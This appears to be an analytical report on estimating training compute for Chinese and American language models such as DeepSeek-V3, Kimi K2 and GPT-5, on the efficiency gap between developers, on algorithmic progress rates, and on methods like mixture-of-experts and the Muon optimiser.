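Dashes in the table mark figures that the developer does not appear to have published. The last column is 6ND, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

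| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Number of chips | Chip-hours | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2,048 | 2.788 million | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | about 36 trillion | – | – | 4.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | – | – | 3.0 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | – | – | 6.8 |
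| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | – | – | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | – | – | 9.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | – | – | – | – |

The figures for Kimi K2, GLM-5 and the V4 models come from their developers' technical reports, *Kimi K2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For Qwen3, a count of 36 trillion tokens reproduces Epoch AI's compute estimate.

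Only the V3 row is complete. An outsider can calculate 6ND for the others but can't check it against chip-hours, so the estimate depends on the declared token count. Export controls may partly explain the missing figures, because a developer that publishes its chips and hours also reveals what hardware it managed to get.

Parameter counts are more reliable. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counted about 754 billion parameters in the files of GLM-5 and its successor GLM-5.1, while Z.ai's own figure is 744 billion. Counting active parameters takes a little more care. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a recent small model from Alibaba, has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, plus a table of another 51 billion, according to *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026). The model only looks up entries in that table, which takes almost no arithmetic, so the table doesn't belong in N.

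Kimi K3 is the most capable model in the table, and its training compute is the hardest to estimate. Its parameter counts come from the model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page. In the launch announcement on its Kimi website, Moonshot left the details of training to a technical report, and Nvidia's model card lists the training data size as undisclosed. With 104 billion active parameters, each trillion training tokens adds 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If Moonshot used as many tokens as for K2, pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as V4 Pro. If it used as many as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, pre-training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

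### What 6ND leaves out

A language model also compares each token with the tokens before it, a step called attention. 6ND doesn't count these comparisons because they involve no parameters. For V3, 6ND gives 222 billion operations per token, while Zhao and colleagues give about 250 billion for texts of 4,096 tokens. Attention adds roughly 13%, which raises V3's pre-training compute from 3.3 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Some developers also count comparisons with later tokens, which the model discards, and this raises the total to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

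The omission is small for short texts but grows with length. If every token attends to all earlier ones, a text 32 times as long needs 32 times as many comparisons per token. At 131,000 tokens, attention in a model like V3 would take about 900 billion operations per token, four times the 6ND figure. Little of V3's training was at such lengths, and context extension took only 4% of its chip-hours. DeepSeek trained V4 on texts that lengthened in stages from 4,000 to a million tokens. V4's design skips most of the comparisons, but 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is still a lower bound for V4 Pro, and estimating the shortfall would require knowing how many tokens DeepSeek used at each length.

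Post-training is the larger omission. Kimi K2 is a good test case because Moonshot later turned it into a reasoning model, Kimi K2 Thinking. K2's pre-training took 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP by 6ND, and Epoch AI lists K2 Thinking at 4.2 × 10^24, 41% more. If attention added 13%, as it did for V3, it would account for about a third of the difference. The remaining 0.8 × 10^24 would have to be post-training, or an allowance for it.

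Training on a token takes six operations per active parameter, but generating one takes only two because there is no backward pass. To use 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP in post-training, K2 Thinking would have had to train on about 4 trillion extra tokens or generate about 13 trillion, which is a lot compared with the 15.5 trillion used in pre-training. It could have done so, but the figure looks more like a generous allowance than a measurement.

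Epoch AI makes no allowance for post-training in its figures for other models. It lists 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for both the Qwen3-235B-A22B that Alibaba released in April 2025 and the reasoning version released that July, although the later model scored almost six points higher on ECI (145.3 against 139.4). That gain equals about five months of progress at the frontier's recent rate. Anyone who compares Qwen3 with K2 Thinking on these figures is comparing a total without post-training to one that includes it.

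The gap between 6ND and the real total has probably widened since. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them. 6ND leaves out all of this, along with the compute used to generate synthetic training text, such as Moonshot's tool-use examples for K2. It includes the compute used to train a model on that text, but not the compute used to produce it.

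All these omissions make a developer look more efficient than it is. If a comparison uses 6ND for a Chinese model and an estimate based on total chip time for an American one, the difference in accounting alone makes the Chinese developer look more efficient.

### Converting chip-hours, including Huawei's

Chip-hours on different hardware aren't comparable until someone converts them. For H800s and H100s this is easy, since their peak speeds are equal and V3 and Llama 3.1 ran at nearly the same utilisation, despite the H800's slower links between chips. In general, the conversion needs both the peak speed and the utilisation of each chip:

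equivalent hours on chip B = hours on chip A × (peak of A × utilisation of A) / (peak of B × utilisation of B)

Suppose a Huawei chip has 80% of the H800's peak speed and achieves 25% utilisation where the H800 achieves 35% (invented values). A million hours on the Huawei chip would equal 570,000 H800 hours. At 15% utilisation, they would equal only 340,000 H800 hours. Data sheets list peak speeds, but utilisation depends on the software, the network and how often chips fail, and developers seldom report it for Huawei hardware. A chip that lacks 8-bit arithmetic also can't provide the speed-up that DeepSeek got from using 8-bit arithmetic.

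Utilisation also depends on the model. The *GLM-5* report notes that DeepSeek chose the number of attention heads (units that each make their own set of comparisons) in V3 to suit the H800, and that this number is wrong for other hardware. Z.ai used a third fewer heads and made each one larger. A model designed around Nvidia's chips may therefore run poorly on Huawei's, or vice versa, so no single conversion rate between the two will hold for every model.

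Z.ai says that it adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend. That doesn't establish which chips it used for training, because much of the work it describes concerns running the finished model. This uncertainty doesn't affect the estimate of GLM-5's training compute, since 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP is the same on any chip. Chip-hours need to be converted to FLOP only when a developer publishes them without a token count.

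Even for Nvidia hardware, published FLOP figures can follow different conventions. *Matryoshka Language Model Suites* (2026) multiplies chip time by peak speed without adjusting for utilisation. The paper acknowledges that this mixes the model's operations with the hardware's idle time, and the method is reasonable for comparing its own training runs. On that convention, however, V3's pre-training would come to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the 6ND figure. A reader comparing the two figures would mistake the difference in convention for a difference in efficiency.

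### How certain the American figures are

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. An entry is normally Confident when the developer reports the figures directly or when utilisation is the only assumption. It is Speculative when even the chips or the training time have to be guessed. The table applies the labels to estimates from Epoch AI's December 2025 data.

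| Model | Developer's country | Estimate (FLOP) | Label | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 3.4 × 10^24 | Confident | 1.1 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 4.2 × 10^23 to 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 4.8 × 10^23 to 4.7 × 10^26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 |
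| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | US | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^27 |
| Grok 3 | US | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 3.5 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^27 |
| Grok 4 | US | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^28 |

Most leading American models of 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, are missing from this table because Epoch AI had no training compute estimates for them.

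The uncertainty in these estimates is far larger than the fourfold gap that Liang described. The training compute estimate for GPT-5 is 16 times the one for Kimi K2 Thinking. If the two errors are independent, the labels imply a 90% interval for that ratio of about 0.25 to about 1,000, so GPT-5 could have taken less compute than K2 Thinking or hundreds of times more.

That probably overstates the doubt. The labels are broad categories, and each one reflects the least certain of three quantities: compute, parameters and training set size. Epoch AI may therefore know a model's compute better than the label suggests if the parameter count is less certain. The labels also involve judgement. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate when explaining its method, but labels it Likely in its data.

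An estimate labeled Confident can still depend on a large assumption. The one for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b nearly doubles depending on which number format OpenAI used. OpenAI disclosed that the model took 2.1 million H100 hours, but it didn't give a token count. To get 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP from those hours, the chips must have run at 66% of their 16-bit peak, which is implausibly fast, or at 33% of their 8-bit peak. At the speed of V3's pre-training, the total would be 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

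When Epoch AI knows neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, it sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the new model's scores. This assumes that the new model is about as efficient as the others on the curve, so using the estimate to calculate an efficiency gap would be circular. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of any analysis that relates compute to benchmark scores.

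## The efficiency gap: compute needed for the same capability

Liang's estimate of 2024 compared two amounts of compute. As a formula, the efficiency gap is

G = (constrained developer's compute for capability c at date t) / (frontier developer's compute for capability c at date t)

Each amount is the least training compute the best developers in that group would need to build a model of capability c, using the methods they have at date t. If G is 1, the two groups are equally efficient, and if it is below 1, the constrained developers are more efficient. Liang put G at about 4.

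Outsiders can often estimate the numerator with 6ND, but the denominator is harder to estimate. A frontier developer uses its largest training runs to reach new capabilities, and it has little reason to rebuild last year's best model with this year's methods and report the compute used. The closest equivalent is a small model trained to be cheap to run, but American developers seldom disclose the training compute for those. Every method of estimating G is therefore a way to estimate the missing denominator.

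### Low prices and ordinary progress

Much of the talk about DeepSeek's efficiency concerned prices. *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies to Ever*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at about a 27th of the cost. That ratio compares what customers paid to use the two models, not the compute used to train them. The price of using a model depends on how much computation each answer takes, what the hardware costs and how much profit the seller wants.

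A model that takes less compute to train can still cost more to use. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and beats it on benchmarks, but it costs more to use because it writes much longer answers at a similar price per token. Prices can understate efficiency gains, as in this case, or overstate them. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That factor dropped to about 3 when they looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition, and allowed for cheaper hardware.

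Another common mistake is to compare a new Chinese model with an old American one. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of GPT-4's compute and scores seven points higher on ECI. But GPT-4 was 21 months old when V3 was released. If methods become three times as efficient each year, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4 in December 2024 with a seventh of the original compute. That would account for the whole saving in compute, though not for V3's higher score. G compares V3 with what American developers could do in December 2024, a tougher standard.

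### Matching models of equal capability

The simplest way to estimate G is to find a Chinese and an American model with the same score and divide one training compute figure by the other. Epoch AI's December 2025 data contain several models that score about as high as DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Released | ECI (90% interval) | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | Multiple of R1's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
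| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 (136.9–141.2) | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 1 |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 138.7 (135.4–140.1) | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 88 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.6 (139.0–143.7) | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 29 April 2025 | 139.4 (134.2–141.3) | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 139.6 (135.2–143.1) | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 1.2 |

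R1 looks almost 90 times as efficient as xAI's Grok 3 (a G of about 0.01), but only about as efficient as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (a G of 0.8). The three models' scores are within a point of each other, so capability doesn't explain the difference, and G depends almost entirely on which American model is used in the denominator.

Grok 3 is a bad baseline for this comparison. Liang compared China's best with the world's best, so the denominator should be the lowest compute that any frontier developer needs, and Grok 3's compute is close to the highest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a week later and scored higher with about a tenth of the compute, a difference too large to come from a week of progress in American methods. A commenter on Scher's post says the developers of Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

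OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b six and a half months after R1, and would have needed more compute to build it in January, when R1 came out. If methods improve threefold a year, the January figure would be 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and G would fall to 0.45. But if OpenAI's chips ran only as fast as DeepSeek's did for V3, gpt-oss-120b took 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and G would be 0.85 even with the date correction. OpenAI may also have trained the model on outputs from its own stronger models, and the figure doesn't include their compute.

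OpenAI's o3-mini would be a much better reference. It is a small reasoning model that came out eleven days after R1 and scored 141.0. Its training compute is unknown, and neither 10^24 nor 10^25 FLOP would be surprising. If it took 10^24, G was at least 4 and Liang's estimate still held in early 2025. If it took 10^25, G was around 0.5 and DeepSeek was ahead.

The American models with compute estimates aren't a representative sample. Outsiders tend to learn a developer's compute when it publicises a giant cluster or releases a model's weights. The developers that get the most out of their chips may well be among those that publish the least. If so, matching on the available figures makes the constrained developers look better than they are.

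G also depends on the capability level at which it is measured. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes the same problem in older work on image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark program of 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44. An old method can reach an easy target with modest extra compute, so new methods seem to add little, but it might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target, so new methods seem to account for nearly all the progress. Similarly, a developer whose models are weak at hacking may need twice the compute to pass an easy hacking test and a hundred times the compute to pass a difficult one.

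### Fitting capability to compute and date

A statistical fit avoids relying on a single pair of models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first computed capability scores for 179 models, using the method behind ECI. They then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods and data, which the paper calls algorithmic quality. A developer with a higher b reaches the same capability with less compute.

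The difficulty is that newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so a simple fit can't tell which of the two made them more capable. Ho and colleagues dealt with this by estimating k from families of models whose developer used the same methods and data at several sizes. They had enough data for three, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model with a compute estimate. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

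exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The uncertainty range for the yearly factor is 1 to 50. Most of this uncertainty comes from k, which differs a lot between the three model families. LLaMA 2 has a k of 0.20, which gives a factor of 4 a year, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives 20. A lower k means compute contributes less, so more of the improvement must come from better methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

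Other approaches in the same paper give different results. Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7 or 3.5, depending on which models count as the frontier, but this probably attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from better methods. A regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20. Matching models within narrow bands of capability gives results from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.

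The value of k can also be used to convert differences in ECI into differences in compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which Epoch AI fixes at 130 and 150, score 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. One ECI point then corresponds to about 28% more compute, and nine points to a tenfold increase. R1's 90% interval is 4.3 points wide, which corresponds to a threefold difference in compute, so uncertainty about the benchmark score alone is nearly as large as the gap Liang described.

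With this conversion, two models no longer need the same score to be comparable:

G = (F of constrained model / F of frontier model) × exp((C of frontier model − C of constrained model) / k)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out five weeks after R1 and is a better reference than Grok 3. R1 took 0.12 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored 2.3 points lower. That score difference is equivalent to a factor of 1.8 in compute, so G is about 0.2. Using the highest or lowest k from Meta's families gives values from 0.20 to 0.27. The compute estimates add far more uncertainty. If the errors behind Epoch AI's two labels are independent, the 90% interval for G runs from about 0.02 to 2.8. Taken at face value, this interval is evidence that DeepSeek needed less than four times Anthropic's compute in early 2025, but it can't establish which company was more efficient.

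Most published fits can't measure G. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a co-author of several such studies concedes that one of them assumed every developer had the same methods at any given date, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could inflate the estimated rate of progress by up to a factor of nine. It is a bigger problem for measuring the gap, because it fixes G at 1 whatever the data. A usable fit would need a separate term for constrained developers, and its estimate for American developers would depend heavily on the few companies whose compute is public.

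The fit also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If frontier methods work best in very large runs, a constrained developer that copies them in a smaller run will save less. G could then be near 1 for models trained with 10^24 FLOP and much higher for models trained with 10^26 FLOP.

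### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that estimates of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability, range from 3-fold to 60-fold. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because the studies measure different things.

The low end comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covered models from 2012 to 2023. The study started from a scaling law, a formula that uses a model's number of parameters and training tokens to predict how well it continues text. It then let both quantities count for more each year, so that one parameter or token in a later model could be worth several in an earlier one. It found that the compute needed for a given quality of prediction fell about threefold a year. It covered only pre-training, so it missed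 the gains from reasoning models.

Scher's post, published in December 2025 by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the high end of the estimates. It measures what Scher calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher picked the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model had, then drew a line through their compute over time. The median line shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average gives a factor of 57, rounded to 60 in the post's title.

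The individual lines range from 2 to 30,000. The steepest starts with Grok 3 and includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week later, so some of its steepness comes from xAI using more compute than it needed. Ho and colleagues warn about a more extreme case. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute, which would amount to a 240-million-fold improvement per year. One critic argued that Scher's whole result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted this but still thought the estimates were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and partly because reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include.

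| Source | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | frontier models, mostly pre-training | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | one researcher's guess, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Scher | catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 | – |
| Scher | overall guess for catch-up in the following year | 20 | 2–200 |

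Alongside the last figure, Scher forecast that some model would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in September 2025, a year later with a twentieth of the compute. We can roughly check this using ECI instead of the index Scher used. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, V3.2-Exp and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B both score 145.0. The Qwen model came out six and a half months later and has only 3 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, 6ND gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a sixth of V3.2-Exp's compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 26 a year. The token count is a guess and the estimate excludes post-training, but a threefold yearly reduction would be hard to reconcile with these two models.

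Frontier progress is slower because reaching a new capability is harder than reproducing an old one. A developer reproducing an old capability can train on text written by stronger models, which a developer at the frontier doesn't have. It also knows that the goal is achievable and can often read how others got there. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without giving anyone access to higher ones on the same compute. The first model to reach a given level also often uses more compute than necessary, which makes the later savings look larger.

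Catch-up progress of 16-fold a year therefore doesn't mean that G is falling. The compute that American developers need for old capabilities also drops quickly, as their small models show. If a Chinese developer and an American developer each need a sixteenth of the compute they needed last year for the same capability, G hasn't changed.

### Working from the lag

The capability lag offers a way to estimate G without finding a matching pair. It uses four quantities:

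- r, the compute behind the constrained developer's model as a share of the compute behind the current frontier model
- g, the factor by which frontier training compute grows each year
- a, yearly algorithmic progress
- T, the capability lag in years

Suppose today's frontier model took F operations. The constrained developer's model took rF, and it is as capable as the frontier model of T years ago. That older model took F / g^T, because frontier compute has grown by a factor of g each year since. A frontier developer who built it again today would need less, since methods have improved by a^T in the meantime: F / (g^T × a^T). Dividing the constrained developer's compute by this amount gives

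G = rF / (F / (ga)^T) = r(ga)^T

In an invented example, a frontier model takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP and a constrained developer's model takes 10^25, so r is 0.25. The lag is six months, and g and a are both 4. The frontier model of six months ago took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, because compute doubles every six months when g is 4. Methods have since become twice as efficient, so a frontier developer could now build that older model with 10^25 FLOP. The constrained developer used the same amount, so G is 1, meaning it is as efficient as the frontier developer despite being six months behind.

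The result changes a lot with the rate of progress and the lag. With r at 0.25 and g at 4, G comes to:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 9.7 |

The same six-month lag can mean that the constrained developer is slightly ahead in efficiency or that it needs nearly four times as much compute, depending on which of the four rates from published estimates is used.

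The right rate depends on what the frontier developer is allowed to use, since the formula assumes that it rebuilds an old capability with today's means. If it could train on the outputs of its own stronger models, a should be a catch-up rate, perhaps 16 or more, but if it had to start from scratch, a would be closer to 3 or 6. A fair comparison gives both developers the same help, so the catch-up rate is the right one for a constrained developer that learned from American models' outputs. Using that rate makes the constrained developer look less efficient than the lower rate would.

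The formula also assumes that frontier compute has grown steadily, which is doubtful. Epoch AI says that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute. If g were 1, G in the invented example would fall to 0.5. Estimating the product of g and a directly avoids this problem. On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. With a k of 0.168, that is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.55 / 0.168), or about 26, each year, which gives a G of 1.3 in the invented example. Using the values of k from Meta's three families gives a range for G of 1.0 to 2.5. This is much narrower than the table's range, but it is based on just twelve models.

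Any error in r changes the estimate of G by the same factor. If the constrained developer's figure leaves out half of its compute and the frontier developer's leaves out none, the true G is twice the estimate. The share also has to refer to individual models, because a developer with a tenth of a rival's chips might use them all for one run while the rival splits its chips evenly among ten, making r equal to 1.

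### Amodei's case that DeepSeek-V3 was on trend

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used reasoning much like the lag formula to argue that DeepSeek's V3 was not unusual. He had an interest in this conclusion, since his company competes with DeepSeek and he had been calling for tighter export controls. But he gave his numbers, so readers can check them.

Amodei began with compute multipliers. A technique with a multiplier of 2 lets a developer get a result for $5 million that used to cost $10 million, or a better one for $50 million that used to cost $100 million. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of about 2, and once in a while finds one of about 10. He guessed that their combined effect is now about 4x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this figure alongside two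 similar estimates.

Amodei's next premise was that enough time had passed by V3's release for a model to cost a third to a quarter as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*. If costs fall fourfold a year, that drop takes 10 to 12 months. He described the American models as about a year old in one passage, but in another, which appears in OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he called V3 close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. In 7 to 10 months, costs would fall only by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2.

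He then estimated that V3 was worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute, an estimate he considered generous to DeepSeek. Multiplying the two factors gives 6 to 8, and he used the upper figure to conclude that it would be normal for V3 to have cost an eighth as much as the American models. He called DeepSeek's costs "on-trend at best and probably not even that", in a passage the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

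Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 7.9 times V3's compute and almost exactly what Amodei's trend predicts. The agreement is weak evidence, because Epoch AI labels its Sonnet figure Speculative and may have based it partly on Amodei's own remark that the model cost "a few $10M's" to train.

The weakest premise is that V3 was worse by a factor of two. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, V3 scores 133.1 on ECI, compared with 128.8 for GPT-4o (May 2024), 130.0 for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 134.3 for the October 2024 version of Sonnet. By this measure, V3 was better than the June Sonnet by about a factor of two in compute and slightly worse than the October one. If V3 was better by a factor of two, the expected saving was only a factor of 1.5 to 2, and DeepSeek beat the trend by a factor of four to five. Amodei might answer that benchmarks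 overstate V3's capability, and the interval for V3's score, 128.6 to 135.6, is wide enough to fit either view.

Readers raised other objections in the comments on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong linking to the essay. One doubted that Sonnet could have cost so little, given how much Nvidia expected to earn from AI chips. That is weak evidence, since developers also use chips for experiments and serving customers. Another thought Amodei had ignored R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. The organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark had called it more important than R1. An argument about V3's pre-training cost doesn't show how efficiently DeepSeek trained reasoning models.

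DeepSeek was reproducing capabilities that American models already had, so V3's compute saving is arguably better compared with the trend in catch-up progress. At that trend's rate of 16-fold a year, a developer 7 to 10 months behind should need only a fifth to a tenth of the original compute to match a model's capability. V3's saving was ordinary by that standard, whether or not V3 was worse than Sonnet.

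Being on trend is also a better result for DeepSeek than Amodei makes it sound. The trend describes what frontier developers could do at the time, so a model exactly on it has a G of 1. On Amodei's premises, an American developer could have built a model as capable as V3 in December 2024 for an eighth of what Sonnet had cost. V3's stated cost was $5.6 million, so G was 1 if Sonnet cost $45 million and 2.2 if it cost $20 million. The gap was still fourfold only if Sonnet cost about $11 million, which is less than "a few $10M's".

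## Model architecture and training dynamics

Comparing finished models can estimate the whole efficiency gap but can't show which methods are responsible. Liang attributed one of his two factors of two to "model structure and training dynamics". Developers can test such methods one at a time by training models that differ in a single respect, and Chinese developers have published several such tests.

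Architecture is the arrangement of calculations that turns a text into a prediction: how many layers the model has, how many experts each layer contains, and how each token draws on earlier ones. Training dynamics covers how the parameters change during training, which depends on several choices:

- The optimiser is the rule that converts prediction errors into changes to the parameters.
- The learning-rate schedule sets how large those changes are at each stage of the run.
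- The batch size is the number of tokens the program processes before each change. Large batches keep more chips busy at once, but past a certain size the model learns less from each token.
- Numerical precision is the number of bits that store each number. Chips process shorter numbers faster, but rounding errors can spoil the training.
- Stability is how smoothly the run proceeds. An unstable run has loss spikes, sudden jumps in error after which the developer may have to return to a saved copy and repeat part of the work.

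### Reading a compute multiplier off two loss curves

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a loss of 2.5 typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−2.5), or 8%. As training compute C grows, loss falls along a curve that researchers usually write as

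L = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the size of the remaining loss, and α determines how fast extra compute reduces it. Solving for C gives the compute needed to reach a given loss:

C = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

A new method's compute multiplier is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same loss. On a graph of loss against compute, with compute on a log scale, the horizontal distance between the two methods' curves represents this ratio.

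Suppose the old method follows L = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(−0.093), using the constants that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted to small modern Transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. A hypothetical new method has the same E (1.9) and α (0.093) but lowers A from 86.2 to 80.8. The old method reaches a loss of 2.675 with 10^22 FLOP. The new method reaches it with 5 × 10^21 FLOP, so its multiplier is 2. Because both curves have the same E and α, the multiplier is 2 at every loss.

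If the new method used the full 10^22 FLOP, it would reach a loss of 2.627. A factor of two in compute therefore changes the loss by less than 0.05, and an error of 0.01 in the measured loss changes the multiplier by about 15%. When a developer publishes only two final losses, readers have to convert them into a multiplier themselves, and the result also depends on the exponent they assume. The best-known study of such curves, by Hoffmann and colleagues, found an α of 0.154. With that value, the same two losses would give a multiplier of only 1.5.

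### Mixture-of-experts models

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained more than 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). The paper measures "efficiency leverage", a compute multiplier relative to a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Leverage rose as the share of active parameters fell and as training compute increased. Ant Group fitted a formula to these results and used it to design a model with 17.5 billion parameters, which achieved a leverage of more than 7.

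Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier studies that mixture-of-experts designs save at most a factor of 2 in compute. They note that researchers have since found better ways to increase the number of experts, which could explain part of the difference. When Moonshot designed Kimi K2, it found that adding experts at fixed training compute consistently lowered the loss, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), an engineer's notes on the model. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, or one in 32. K2 uses 8 of 384, or one in 48, and Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896, or one in 56.

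FLOP counts overstate the efficiency of sparse mixture-of-experts models because they leave out memory and communication. A sparser model needs more memory to hold its inactive experts and more traffic between chips to route tokens to the right ones. A sevenfold saving in FLOP is therefore likely to be a smaller saving in chip-hours, especially on chips with slow interconnects like the H800.

### The Muon optimiser

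For almost a decade, developers trained nearly all language models with the AdamW optimiser. It adjusts each parameter separately, using running averages of the gradient (the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the loss) and of the gradient's size.

Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates a whole matrix of parameters at once. It first averages recent gradients into a matrix of proposed changes. A few strong directions usually dominate this matrix, so Muon uses several rounds of matrix multiplication to bring all the directions to roughly the same strength, which lets the model also learn along the weaker ones. It then rescales the result to about the size of an AdamW update. Developers still use AdamW for some parts of the model, such as the table that converts tokens into numbers.

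Moonshot adapted Muon to large models by adding weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and adjusting the size of the updates, according to *MuonAll* (2025). Moonshot then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 5.7 trillion tokens. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot found Muon about twice as efficient as Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, with model size and training data balanced to make the best use of compute.

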